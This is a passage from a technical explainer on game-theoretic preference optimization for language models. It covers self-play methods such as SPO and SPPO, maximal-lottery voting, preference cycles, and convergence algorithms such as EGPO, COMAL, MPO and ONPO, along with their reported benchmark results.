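Nash-MD trains a policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy, and sampling from that mixture is slow. Self-play is simpler because the policy's only opponent is a copy of its current self. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is enough to find an equilibrium of the preference game, and names the algorithm Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently develops a version for language models with the same full name, abbreviated SPPO. Both algorithms aim at the equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty.

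### One learner against its own copy

The proof uses the idea of regret, which is how much more a learner could have earned with the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight. Suppose a learner uses the policies π_1, ..., π_T over T rounds and plays each one against a copy of itself. Its regret is

R_T = max_π Σ_t P(π beats π_t) − Σ_t P(π_t beats π_t).

Many algorithms keep regret low, meaning that R_T / T approaches zero against any sequence of opponents. The argument that low regret leads to an equilibrium has four steps.

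1. Every policy wins half the time against its own copy, so the second sum is T/2.
2. For any policy π, the average of P(π beats π_t) over the rounds is therefore at most 1/2 + R_T / T.
3. The win rate is linear in the opponent's policy, so this average equals P(π beats π̄), where π̄ is the average of the learner's policies.
4. The two win rates add up to 1, so P(π̄ beats π) ≥ 1/2 − R_T / T for every π.

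As R_T / T shrinks, the average policy's guaranteed win rate approaches 50 percent. The argument also works with a KL penalty, because the average policy's penalty is at most the average penalty of the policies that make it up.

Swamy and colleagues prove the result by imagining two learners that run the same algorithm from the same starting policy. Because the game is symmetric and constant-sum, both learners face the same gains in every round and make the same updates, so their policies stay identical and one learner is enough.

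One suitable algorithm is multiplicative weights:

π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y) exp( η P(y beats π_t) ).

This is a mirror descent step without the pull toward the reference policy. With n responses, a uniform starting policy and a well-chosen step size η, a standard bound gives R_T / T ≤ √(log n / 2T). For 100 responses and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.05, so the average policy wins at least 45 percent of the time against any opponent. Swamy and colleagues show that the error shrinks roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T if one policy beats all others by a clear margin.

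In a general-sum game, even a symmetric one, low regret does not guarantee that the average policy is an equilibrium. Suppose one of the two stag hunters from the earlier example learns by playing against a copy, and both hunt stag in half the rounds and both hunt hare in the other half. The learner earns 2.5 on average. Always hunting hare would have earned 2 and always hunting stag 1.5, so the learner has no regret. But the average policy, which picks stag or hare with equal probability, is not an equilibrium. Against an opponent who uses it, the policy itself earns 1.75, while always hunting hare earns 2. The proof fails here because the payoff against a copy differs between policies.

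The guarantee also applies only to the average policy, and the latest policy may keep cycling around the equilibrium.

### What a second model would cost

The older approach, called dueling, trains two policies against each other. Swamy and colleagues note that adversarial training is often unstable with neural networks, and that storing both models can be difficult. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer data. A policy with 8 billion parameters needs about 128 gigabytes, and a separate opponent of the same size would double that.

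Self-play also makes better use of samples, since each response can serve both as a candidate and as an opponent for the others. Comparing responses still takes more computation than scoring them. Scoring five responses takes five calls to a reward model, while comparing every pair takes ten calls to a preference model that reads two responses at a time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* explains how the General Preference Model avoids most of this extra computation by turning each response into a vector once and then comparing the vectors.

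The theorem still requires averaging the policies, which would mean storing many past models, as in fictitious play. In practice, Swamy and colleagues keep the policy that does best on validation data, and Wu and colleagues report the policy from each round separately. Neither choice has the theorem's guarantee, which applies to the average.

### Win rates as rewards

SPO samples several responses and rewards each one with its win rate against the others. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use these rewards. They act like scores from a reward model that changes with the policy, so a response that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one later, once the policy's other responses have improved.

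Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. They compared it with a reward model that they updated throughout training. On cyclic preferences over three options, SPO came very close to the equilibrium, while the policy trained with the reward model typically settled on a single option. When a true reward determined the preferences, SPO generally learned at least as quickly. When random errors reversed some comparisons, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise.

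SPPO adapts the method to language models. Each round works as follows.

1. The current policy π_t writes five responses to each prompt.
2. A preference model compares every pair. Each response's estimated win rate, w(y), is its average win probability against all five responses, counting 1/2 against itself.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses go into the training data.
4. Training adjusts the new policy π to make log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) as close as possible to η( w(y) − 1/2 ), measured by the squared difference.
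5. The new policy replaces π_t.

For example, a response that beats the other four with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 has a win rate of (3.0 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7, so the target for its log-ratio is 0.2η. A response with a win rate of 1/2 should keep its probability.

The target approximates the multiplicative weights update. The exact update subtracts a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and Wu and colleagues replace this constant with η/2. This works well for small η, because the average win rate under π_t is 1/2. For large η, the true constant can be much larger than η/2, and then no policy can meet all the targets.

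Wu and colleagues contrast the SPPO loss with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios, so it can fall even if the preferred response does not become more likely. SPPO instead sets a separate target for each response.

### Results with SPPO

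Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds on about 60,000 prompts, using a third of them in each round. Their preference model, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters. They measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy's responses to its own on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, correcting for response length. Before this training, the model scored 17.1 percent. They also ran three rounds each of DPO and IPO, a related method that sets a target for the gap between the two log-ratios.

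| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |

SPPO also raised the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9 to 38.8 percent. These models date from 2024, so the comparison between methods matters more now than the scores. Comparing each response with one other instead of all five made little difference; the third-round score was 28.3 percent.

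The theorem explains little of this success. With three rounds, the bound above allows an error of 0.34 even if there are only two possible responses. The step size was also very large (η = 1,000). An exact update would multiply the odds of a response with a win rate of 0.6 over one with a win rate of 0.5 by exp(100), so training presumably moved the policy only part of the way toward its targets.

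SPPO's final policy was probably not an equilibrium either. An equilibrium policy cannot lose to any other policy under the judge that defines the game, but IPO's third-round policy did better than SPPO's with PairRM as judge. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long responses. If so, a policy closer to the equilibrium of PairRM's game might have been worse by other standards. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), treats the win-rate margins as poorly calibrated and adjusts them based on how similar the two responses are in meaning.

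### The equilibrium as a voting rule

Swamy and colleagues call the equilibrium a minimax winner, another name for the maximal lottery. If one response beats every other by a majority (the Condorcet winner), this voting rule picks it, and otherwise it randomizes.

One argument for this voting rule is that irrelevant options affect it less than they affect reward training. In the earlier example with five judges, C beats A by three votes to two, so both methods select C when those are the only options. Adding B, which no judge ranks first, makes reward training switch to A, while the game still selects C.

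*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reproduced this switch in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using the names of colors as responses and 2,048 simulated comparisons. Reward training moved almost all the probability from one color to another when a third color became available, but SPO did not. When preferences were cyclic, SPO gave the three colors roughly equal probability, whereas reward training settled on one arbitrary color. Real responses are far longer and more varied than three color names, so these experiments mainly confirm that the algorithms behave as the theory predicts.

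Another argument for maximal lotteries is that they are consistent. If two groups of judges separately produce the same lottery, their combined votes produce it too. Swamy and colleagues consider this useful when developers reuse and merge datasets. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, proved that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies both this condition and a second one about similar options. The paper also quotes an earlier remark that "nothing could be fairer" than such a lottery, though the public would first have to be consulted, "and perhaps educated". Randomness is less of an obstacle for language models, which usually draw their responses at random.

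The equilibrium policy does not give responses in proportion to their support. If 51 percent of people prefer A to B and these are the only responses, it always gives A. Swamy and colleagues criticize reward training for the same reason, that it can always favor one side of an almost evenly split population. The equilibrium policy protects minorities only when preferences form a cycle that prevents any response from beating all the others.

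A majority of all judges may also hide differences between groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies the rule to votes from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. The lottery based on all votes always picks Gemini 2.5 Pro, although this model does less well among voters who write their prompts in certain languages. A modified lottery that spreads probability over several models has a higher win rate in the worst-served language group.

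*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) rejects the comparison with voting. It argues that P(y beats y') should represent one decision maker's uncertainty about which response is better, not the share of people who prefer y. On that view, there are no voters to treat fairly, so the case for randomizing would need a different basis, such as protection against errors in the preference model.

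### Strength of preference and distortion

Votes show which response people prefer, but not how strongly. Suppose 51 percent of people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 49 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone votes for the response they value more, A wins, even though its average value is 0.31 and B's is 0.75. A method's distortion is the ratio between the best possible average and the average the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations.

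Noise in people's choices can reveal some of the missing information. Suppose each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with scores equal to k times these values. With k = 100, choices are almost free of error and A still wins 51 percent of comparisons. With k = 10, people in the first group choose A only 73 percent of the time, because they only slightly prefer it, and people in the second group almost never choose it. A then wins 37 percent of comparisons, so B wins the majority.

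Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that Nash learning has a distortion of about k/2 for large k, and that no method based on such comparisons can guarantee less. RLHF has a higher distortion. The difference becomes exponential when the policy has to stay near the reference policy, and RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the compared pairs are not independent draws. This is a strong argument for the game over reward training, but the guarantee is weak, because for k = 100 the best response could be about 50 times as valuable on average as what the equilibrium provides.

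A different version of distortion places judges and responses in a common space and measures a judge's dissatisfaction with a response by the distance between them. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) proves that every response the maximal lottery might draw has a total distance from the judges at most 4 + √17, or about 8.1, times the smallest possible. For comparison, *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) recounts that no rule that picks a single response from judges' rankings without randomness can guarantee a factor below 3. It also warns that rules designed for one version of distortion can perform poorly under the other.

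### How often judges are cyclic

When there is no preference cycle among the top responses, the equilibrium is a single response, and a reward model could in principle select it too. The practical case for a game therefore depends partly on how common such cycles are. Human data on this are scarce. Swamy and colleagues cite psychological and economic studies from 1954 to 1970, which predate language models. To find a cycle, people must compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, and many preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt.

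The LMArena result gives some indirect evidence about whether human preferences contain cycles. The maximal lottery always picked one model, which implies that this model beat or tied with every other, so there was no cycle at the top. But the result averages votes over many prompts, which could hide cycles on individual prompts.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, had a preference model compare every pair in sets of 64 responses. In 73.8 percent of the sets, the response with the highest average win rate was also the Condorcet winner. Some of the other sets had a different Condorcet winner, so cycles prevented one in at most 26.2 percent of the sets.

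Some of the cycles in a model's judgments may be mistakes. Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models and compared their average prediction with the choices of a language model that stood in for people. The prediction was wrong in 24.3 percent of comparisons, and in 40.6 percent of those where the five models disagreed most. If errors were independent and each pair had a 24.3 percent chance of one, 18 percent of all sets of three responses would form a cycle even if the true preferences had no cycles. Real errors are probably not independent, so 18 percent is only a rough guide.

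Another approach is to check whether preference models improve when they can represent cycles. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, adding a cyclic part to a Bradley-Terry model raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 55.9 to 57.6 percent for a small model and from 70.1 to 71.0 percent for a larger one. These gains are small and could partly come from the model's extra flexibility. The benchmark tests whether models recognize better answers, so it is not designed to reveal cycles in people's preferences.

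The evidence suggests that the game and a ranking by average win rate often select the same response, but there is too little of it to say how often they would differ if the judges were human.

### Approximating the equilibrium without retraining

For each prompt, Hosseini and colleagues draw N responses from an existing model and have a preference model compare every pair. They then solve the game restricted to these responses and draw the final answer from its equilibrium. The method doesn't train the policy, so it also works with models that are only accessible through an online service.

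Two proposed methods solve the small game. Best-of-Nash computes the exact equilibrium by linear programming. Nash Mirror Descent uses self-play: it starts with equal probabilities, repeatedly shifts probability toward responses with high win rates, and returns the average policy over all rounds. Averaging is easy here because each policy is a list of N numbers. Each round also uses the latest win rates as a forecast of the next round's, which speeds up convergence. For 64 responses, 177 rounds are enough to reduce the error in this small game to 0.05, compared with about 830 under the bound for multiplicative weights.

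Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods with 64 samples per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without preference training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the answers against reference answers on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, with draws counting as half a win. The table also includes a simpler method that picks the response with the highest average win rate among the 64.

| Dataset | Single sample | Highest average win rate | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
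|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

Most of the gain comes from choosing among many samples. Best-of-Nash beats the simpler method by only 1 to 3 percentage points, which could be chance with 100 prompts. On the summaries, both equilibrium methods matched a DPO-trained version of the model.

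Comparisons may still be more useful than scores. In a separate test on HelpSteer2, Hosseini and colleagues trained a preference model and a Bradley-Terry reward model from the same base model on the same data. With 128 samples to choose from, Best-of-Nash won 68 percent of the time and the reward model's top choice won 64 percent. The difference could come from more accurate comparisons rather than from the equilibrium itself.

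They also compared their methods with Nash-MD training on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Training raised the win rate from 34.2 to 41.5 percent, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5 percent and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0 percent without any training. But the trained model writes only one response per prompt, whereas the other two methods need 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons.

The theoretical guarantee depends on the preference model's typical error ε and a coverage number C, which is one divided by the probability of the model's least likely response. Hosseini and colleagues measure failure by the duality gap, which in this game is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds 1/2. For Best-of-Nash, the gap is at most 3εC if the number of samples N is at least 4C log(2/ε). With 64 samples and an error of 0.05, the guarantee covers at most four equally likely responses, and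 with four the bound is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For long texts, C is far too large for the guarantee to be useful, so the support for these methods comes from the experiments. The methods also can't help when the original model almost never writes a good response, because they only choose among its samples.

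## Convergence: COMAL, magnetic preference optimization and extragradient

The self-play theorem covers only the average of all policies from training, and storing them all is impractical. At 16-bit precision, 1,000 versions of a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 16 terabytes. Averaging the models' parameters does not average their output probabilities, so it is no substitute. In practice, developers use the latest policy, which may keep circling the equilibrium without getting closer. Several newer algorithms address this problem, some by reaching the equilibrium of the penalized game and others by reaching the equilibrium of the original game, which has the full 50 percent guarantee.

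### Circling in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Against a copy of this policy, the win rates of the three moves are

- rock: 1/2 + (s − p)/2
- paper: 1/2 + (r − s)/2
- scissors: 1/2 + (p − r)/2

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. With a step size of η = 2, the multiplicative weights update multiplies the probabilities r, p and s of rock, paper and scissors by exp(s − p), exp(r − s) and exp(p − r), then rescales them to add up to 1. If training starts from 50 percent rock and 25 percent each of paper and scissors, these factors are 1, 1.28 and 0.78, and the next policy plays 49, 32 and 19 percent. The probability of paper keeps growing because paper beats rock. Scissors then overtakes paper, and rock eventually becomes common again.

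| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL divergence of the policy from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 32% | 53% | 15% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 9% | 51% | 40% | 0.23 |
| 9 | 14% | 10% | 76% | 0.40 |
| 12 | 66% | 3% | 31% | 0.63 |

The average of these policies over rounds 0 to 12 does much better than the latest policy against the best opponent, which beats the average 54 percent of the time and the latest policy 68 percent of the time.

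A smaller step size slows the outward drift but does not stop it. In each round, the divergence KL(equilibrium ‖ policy) grows by log Z, where Z is the sum of the three probabilities after multiplication and before rescaling. The exponents average to zero under the current policy because a policy ties against itself. Since the exponential function is convex, Z is at least 1, so the divergence never shrinks. The same argument applies to any preference game whose equilibrium gives every response a positive probability.

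Circling depends on cyclic preferences. If one response beats every other, multiplicative weights with a small enough step size converges to it. The limited evidence on judges suggests that most prompts have such a winner, so circling may affect only a minority.

In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) showed the effect in a simulation with three responses. B beats A with probability 0.9, C beats B with probability 0.9, and A beats C with probability 0.8. The equilibrium policy produces A and C 36 percent of the time each and B 27 percent. SPPO and repeated rounds of DPO and IPO all moved away from this equilibrium.

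### The regularized equilibrium as a zero residual

With a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy satisfies log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + P(y beats π)/β + constant. A residual measures how far a policy is from this condition. For an opponent μ, it is

e(y) = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − P(y beats μ) / β.

A policy is the regularized equilibrium exactly when its residual against itself (μ = π) is the same for every response.

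Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, build a training loss from this condition. It generalizes the loss used in IPO, short for identity preference optimization. Training draws two responses y and y' and minimizes the average of

( e(y) − e(y') )².

Suppose the policy stores a separate raw score for each of n responses and makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. If training draws the pairs uniformly and holds the opponent fixed while it computes the gradient, the gradient for the score of y is

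(4/n) × ( e(y) − average residual ).

So, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the gradient is the residual. A gradient step of size ηβn/4 gives

log π_new(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y beats μ) + constant,

which is a mirror descent step in the penalized game.

In the earlier example with two responses, A beats B with probability 0.9, the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and β = 1. At the reference policy, the residuals are −0.7 for A and −0.3 for B. With η = 0.5, the first three steps raise A's log-odds from 0 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, approaching the equilibrium value of 0.4.

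Many earlier methods define each new policy as the solution to a separate optimization problem, which a few gradient steps solve only approximately. With this loss, each update is a single gradient step. The loss also doesn't require estimating a response's full win rate. Training can instead sample a third response from the opponent, use the judge to compare it with y and with y', and put the two results into the loss as zeros and ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that this gives the correct gradient on average.

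Drawing y and y' uniformly is harder, because almost all possible texts are meaningless. Online IPO methods draw at least some responses from the current policy, and often draw y and y' from it too. The third response is then unnecessary, but the gradient for each response is multiplied by that response's probability, so training barely corrects the scores of rare responses. In simulations with ten responses, this version lacked EGPO's steady exponential convergence.

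Methods differ mainly in the opponent they use for win rates and in what they do with the reference policy.

| Method | Opponent | Reference policy | Equilibrium the latest policy can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | current policy | none | neither, if the equilibrium mixes a cycle |
| Mirror descent with a penalty, INPO | current policy | fixed | regularized |
| Nash-MD | mixture of current and reference policy | fixed | regularized |
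| EGPO | look-ahead policy | fixed | regularized |
| MPO, in theory | current policy | refreshed now and then | original |
| COMAL | current policy | refreshed after each solved game | original |
| ONPO | current and previous policy | none | original |

INPO, or iterative Nash policy optimization, is a 2024 algorithm that approximates penalized mirror descent. The remaining methods are explained below.

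### When plain mirror descent converges

Researchers disagree about whether the last iterate of plain mirror descent converges in the penalized game. Munos and colleagues cite a last-iterate convergence result for this kind of update, whereas Zhou and colleagues list convergence only for the average policy. Whether the last iterate converges depends on the step size and the penalty.

Rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy shows why. Near the equilibrium, each round rotates the policy's deviation from the equilibrium and multiplies its length by

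√( (1 − ηβ)² + η²/12 ).

The penalty shrinks the deviation through the first term, and the cyclic preferences stretch it through the second. The factor is below 1 only if η < 2β / (β² + 1/12). For β = 0.05, this limit is about 1.2. A step size of 0.5 shrinks the deviation by 1.4 percent per round, but a step size of 2 increases it by 7 percent. The penalty still prevents the policy from drifting away indefinitely, so the policy circles the equilibrium at a distance. Without a penalty, the limit is zero, so no step size shrinks the deviation.

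Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues give a condition that covers every preference game. If training starts from the reference policy and η ≤ β / (β² + 0.5), then after k steps

KL(equilibrium ‖ latest policy) ≤ (1 − ηβ/2)^k × KL(equilibrium ‖ reference policy).

Mirror descent therefore converges in the penalized game if its steps are small enough relative to the penalty. Claims that it cycles are correct for the game without a penalty and can be correct for larger steps. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, mirror descent did about as well as EGPO when β was large, which fits this explanation.

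The guaranteed convergence is slow when steps are small. For β = 0.008, the penalty strength in the Nash-MD summarization experiment, the condition allows a step size of at most 0.016. At that step size, the bound on the divergence takes about 11,000 steps to halve.

### Extragradient: look ahead, then correct

Ordinary mirror descent computes its update against the current policy, which has changed by the end of the step. Extragradient methods first estimate where the policy will be, so each EGPO round has two steps.

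1. Take a mirror descent step from π_t, using win rates against π_t. The result is the look-ahead policy.
2. Go back to π_t and take the step again, using win rates against the look-ahead policy. The result is π_{t+1}.

In rock-paper-scissors, looking ahead turns the outward spiral into an inward one, even without a penalty. With the same starting policy and step size as in the table, the method plays the three moves 28, 45 and 27 percent of the time after three rounds, and 32, 37 and 31 percent after 12 rounds.

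With exact win rates and a penalty, Zhou and colleagues prove that

KL(equilibrium ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T × KL(equilibrium ‖ π_0).

The stated condition on the step size is η ≤ 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. For language models, this would make the steps extremely small. But n enters the proof only through a loose bound on the size of the preference table. Because no preference probability exceeds 1, the same proof works with 1 in place of n, giving η ≤ 1/(β + 3). For β = 0.008, the convergence bound then halves about every 260 rounds at the largest allowed step size, with two steps per round.

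The proof uses the same cancellation of win rates that makes the penalized game strictly monotone, here between the look-ahead policy and the equilibrium. The remaining terms come from the gap between the look-ahead policy and the next policy, and a small step size controls them.

Noisy win rates add a term of 4σ² log(3n)/β to the bound, where σ² measures the noise. Zhou and colleagues emphasize that the convergence rate stays the same, but the added term can be very large. If each win rate comes from a single verdict, σ² can be as high as 1/4. With β = 0.008 and n = 10 responses, the term can then reach about 425, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

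A weak penalty also brings EGPO close to the equilibrium of the original game. With a uniform reference policy and β = ε/(4 log n), its latest policy reaches a duality gap of at most ε, and the number of rounds required grows roughly as 1/ε. This version of the theorem has little direct use for language models, because a uniform distribution over all texts is a useless reference policy.

### COMAL: solve, replace the reference, repeat

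*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the bias from regularization as unavoidable when the goal is to solve the original game. COMAL, a convergent meta-algorithm by Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, removes this bias by repeatedly changing the reference policy instead of weakening the penalty.

1. Solve the penalized game with the current policy π_t as the reference policy. The solution is π_{t+1}.
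2. Make π_{t+1} the new reference policy.

The fixed-point formula for the penalized game gives

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + P(y beats π_{t+1}) / β + constant.

This looks like multiplicative weights with step size 1/β, except that the win rates are measured against the new policy instead of the old one. Extragradient approximates this kind of update with a look-ahead policy.

A short calculation shows why COMAL does not spiral outward. Let ν be an equilibrium of the original game. Averaging the formula over responses from ν, averaging it again over responses from π_{t+1} and subtracting gives

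KL(ν ‖ π_t) − KL(ν ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + [ P(ν beats π_{t+1}) − 1/2 ] / β.

A divergence is never negative, and ν wins at least half the time against any policy, so the right side cannot be negative. Therefore, no round moves the policy farther from ν. The 1/2 is the new policy's win rate against itself, so this argument also depends on the game being symmetric and constant-sum.

The calculation works for any positive β, so the penalty does not have to shrink over time. A smaller β makes more progress per round but makes each penalized game harder to solve. Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, one round removes 13 percent of the deviation for β = 0.5 and 83 percent for β = 0.05.

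Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, which restores the guarantee of at least a 50 percent win rate against any other policy. The result still holds when each penalized game is solved only approximately, as long as every round makes enough progress. In their simulation with three responses, COMAL reached the equilibrium, while INPO settled at a different point and its gap stayed constant.

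The convergence theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. This is unrealistic for language models, which can produce many bad responses that would have zero probability in any equilibrium. The result for magnetic preference optimization suggests that this assumption may not be necessary.

COMAL also drops the fixed penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, so the policy may drift toward unfamiliar responses on which the preference model is unreliable.

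### Magnetic preference optimization: a refreshed anchor

Magnetic preference optimization (MPO), by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, uses the same principle. The reference policy acts as a magnet that attracts the current policy. Each step maximizes

(average win rate against the current policy) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t).

For small enough η, the divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ per step. Wang and colleagues note that the update is equivalent to penalized mirror descent with a step size of η/(1 + ηβ). Unlike methods such as INPO, MPO periodically replaces the magnet with the latest policy.

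If each penalized game is solved before the magnet moves, the magnets converge to an equilibrium of the original game. Wang and colleagues prove this for any initial magnet that gives every available response a positive probability, even if the equilibrium does not use every response. Because it is hard to tell when a language model has reached the equilibrium of a penalized game, they move the magnet after a fixed number of steps.

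The convergence theorem does not cover their implementation, which saves memory by using a single frozen copy of the policy as both the magnet and the opponent until the next refresh. Training therefore moves the policy toward the best penalized reply to that copy. If training reached that reply, the result would be a multiplicative weights update with step size 1/β, which spirals outward in rock-paper-scissors.

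### Optimistic mirror descent: reuse the last comparison

EGPO needs new comparisons for its look-ahead policy. Optimistic Nash policy optimization (ONPO) instead predicts the next win rates from the last two rounds. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, write the method as two linked updates, which combine into

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η [ 2 P(y beats π_t) − P(y beats π_{t−1}) ] + constant.

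If a response's win rate has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, the bracketed term is 0.4, the value the win rate would reach if it fell by the same amount again. Using this extrapolated value dampens the circling.

ONPO works on the original game without a penalty. The duality gap of its average policy shrinks as 1/T, compared with 1/√T for ordinary mirror descent. An early version of the paper has no guarantee for the latest policy, but the version that Zhang and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 adds a proof that this policy converges exponentially.

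ONPO and INPO avoid estimating win rates. Their updates depend on win rates against a particular policy. When both responses are sampled from that policy, a single judgment of which is better is enough. ONPO trains the new policy to raise the log-odds of the winner over the loser by η/2, which reproduces the full update on average. Zhang and colleagues calculate that SPPO, by contrast, would need more than 100 comparisons to estimate one response's win rate to within 0.1.

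### Results with language models

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on prompts from UltraFeedback. COMAL ran for 18 rounds, using INPO to solve the penalized games and replacing the reference policy every six rounds. Iterative IPO replaces its reference policy after every round. The judge averaged the preference probabilities of two reward models and also scored the final models on AlpacaEval prompts.

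| Opponent | COMAL's win rate, Llama | COMAL's win rate, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| IPO | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |

The methods in the Llama comparison differ in both algorithm and constraint strength. Iterative IPO and INPO became much worse after six rounds, so the table shows their best versions. COMAL avoided this decline partly because it constrained each step 50 times more strongly from the seventh round on. When iterative IPO and INPO used the stronger constraint throughout, they remained stable but lost to COMAL more often. The Qwen results are easier to interpret because all methods used the same constraint.

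COMAL's lead mostly disappears with GPT-4 as judge. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model trained with COMAL scored 53.5 percent, compared with 51.6 for INPO and 50.6 for iterative IPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, it scored 41.3 percent, below iterative IPO's 43.8. With Qwen, iterative IPO was slightly ahead on both benchmarks. These benchmarks compare each model with a fixed opponent, which is not what COMAL optimizes. Still, the results suggest that much of its advantage is specific to the training judge. COMAL did not noticeably damage the models' general abilities. The Llama model's score on grade-school math, for instance, went from 77.0 to 77.5 percent.

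Zhou and colleagues compared EGPO with other methods, using Gemma-2-2B models as both policy and judge. They trained a policy with each method for ten passes over safety-related prompts and kept the two best versions of each. The table shows the version from each method that did best against the reference policy.

| Method | Win rate against the reference policy | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
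| EGPO | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD, with the IPO loss | 72.9% | 54.2% |
| Mirror descent, with the IPO loss | 72.8% | 57.2% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 52.1% |
| Online IPO, pairs from the policy | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| Nash-MD, original implementation method | 55.2% | 73.6% |

The two versions of Nash-MD differ by almost 18 percentage points, far more than EGPO's lead over the better one. How researchers turn an algorithm into gradient steps may therefore matter more than which algorithm they choose. MPO beats Nash-MD directly but does slightly worse against the reference policy, a result Zhou and colleagues describe as non-transitive. The three policies do not form a cycle, however, since both methods beat the reference policy.

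Wang and colleagues tested MPO on safety prompts with Gemma-2B. GPT-4o preferred its responses to those of the starting model 51.8 percent of the time after one round of self-play and 79.5 percent after three, with ties counted separately. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only 30.1 percent, with 54.2 percent ties. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 questions, but these differences are too large to be chance alone. Refreshing the magnet also worked better than keeping it fixed, which supports the method's main idea. Four rounds with Llama-3-8B raised the average on six benchmarks of general abilities only slightly, from 33.2 to 34.0 percent.

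Zhang and colleagues evaluated ONPO with GPT-4 as judge but trained it with a different preference model. During training, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and a tournament among them selected a winner and a loser to train on.

| Method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
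| SPPO | 33.1% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 48.6% | 36.4% |

This is better evidence of real improvement than a win under the training judge, but it doesn't show that the policies are close to an equilibrium. Both benchmarks use a fixed opponent, and a policy can do well against one opponent while losing badly to another. Training a new opponent to beat the final policy would test the 50 percent guarantee more directly, but none of these experiments did this.

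The experiments also fall far outside the theorems' conditions. ONPO's 1/T bound assumes a step size of at most 1/2, but Zhang and colleagues used values between about 67 and 200. COMAL's settings correspond to step sizes of 500 and 10, while the mirror descent theorem would allow at most about 0.001 and 0.07. Neural network training does not carry out such large steps in full, so these runs may still be stable, but that stability would not follow from the theorems.

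### Finding responses that the policy rarely writes

Most of these convergence results assume that the algorithm has access to the win rate of every response. In practice, it gets information only about the responses it samples. If a good response has a probability of one in a billion, a million samples will almost certainly miss it.

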